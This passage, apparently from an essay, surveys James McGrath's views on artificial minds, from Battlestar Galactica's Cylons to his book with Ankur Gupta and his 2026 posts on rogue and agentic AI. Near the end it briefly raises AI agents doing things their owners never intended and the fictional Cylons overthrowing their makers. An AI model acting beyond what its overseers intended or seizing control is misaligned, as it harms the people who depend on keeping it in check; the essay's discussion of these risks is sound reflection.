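None of this obliges the Colonials to trust Cylons. They may defend themselves, lock up the dangerous ones and keep all of them away from the defence computers. Even after we recognize a machine as a person and treat it as one, we still have to decide how much power to give it.

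### What McGrath fears from real machines

For years McGrath's main fear was that artificial minds would share all our shortcomings. In his post on *Chappie* he calls this the scariest thing about them, and says he had also tried to make the point in the 2011 chapter. The Cylons illustrate it rather well, since the slaves of one generation become the tyrants of the next. When Elon Musk described AI as the biggest threat to humanity, McGrath wrote in 2017 that this was a bold claim given other threats such as climate change and poverty, but added that Musk wasn't necessarily wrong.

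McGrath became interested in real AI through these stories. In *Butler professors co-author book about generative AI and education*, a student newspaper article, he told Ollie Fitzgerald that science fiction kept raising the questions of whether a robot could be a person, have a soul or deserve rights. He wrote the book with Ankur Gupta, a computer scientist at Butler, with whom he had already written an article about ethics. That article, *Writing a Moral Code* (McGrath and Gupta, 2018), compares the programming of autonomous machines with the way humans deliberate about right and wrong, and treats our dealings with the machines we create as part of the moral challenge of living in a community.

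When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, McGrath was at moments certain that it must truly understand and reason. Gupta explained how it worked and talked him out of this. By August 2023 McGrath was writing on Patheos (2023) that teachers should treat it much as mathematics teachers treat the calculator, by making sure everyone has it, giving little credit for what it makes easy, and basing more of the grade on higher skills.

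McGrath and Gupta (2025) write in *Understanding Generative AI*, the book's first chapter, that a language model has no thoughts, feelings or self-awareness, and that it produces the word "I" because the people who wrote its training text did. They consider it unlike anything science fiction had imagined, and they don't think a robot body would change that, because the model would still not know that words refer to things in the world. They decline to say when, or whether, machines will match human intelligence in general, and jokingly call their refusal an "intellectual insurance policy".

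Writing alone, McGrath is more tentative. In *Can a Chatbot Reason?* (2025), he recounts an online argument with someone who thought language models reason. He compares a chatbot to a chess program, which plays as if it wanted to win although we have no grounds for thinking it wants anything. He suspects that crucial parts of human reasoning depend on conscious experience. He denies, though "not adamantly", that imitating language is the same as reasoning, and says he is open to persuasion.

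McGrath and Gupta wrote that language models cannot solve complex problems unless their training data covered them, and that we will always need humans to generate new knowledge. AI's mathematical results of 2026 count heavily against both claims. They give McGrath some reason to accept that machines reason, but they don't show that the systems feel anything. He can consistently accept that machines reason and still doubt that they are conscious, as long as he gives up the idea that reasoning of this quality requires consciousness. If he keeps that idea, the results are also evidence that the machines are conscious, and his 2011 condition would require us to ask about their rights.

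In his latest posts, McGrath sees people as the source of the danger. In *Religion And Rogue AI* (September 2026), he writes that his big concern is that humans will treat the work of their own hands as divine, not that AI will become sentient and rebel. This is the Bible's old objection to idols. In 2018 he had imagined superintelligent machines as possible prophets or gurus. The two positions are compatible, since a machine would be worth listening to if it understood God better than we do, but not if it only imitated speech. However, worshippers may not be able to tell which kind they have.

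A week later, in *Agentic AI Apocalypse?* (2026), McGrath told readers that today's AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, are "not Skynet", the computer system that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films. He directed attention to the humans who control them. This is a useful correction for anyone who would worry about machines only once they became conscious. But an agent doesn't have to be sentient to do something its owners never intended, as McGrath himself pointed out in 2015 when he wrote about robots without self-awareness and the fear that our safeguards might not be enough. The fall of the Colonies required both kinds of failure, since Baltar gave away the access he controlled and the Cylons decided how to use it.
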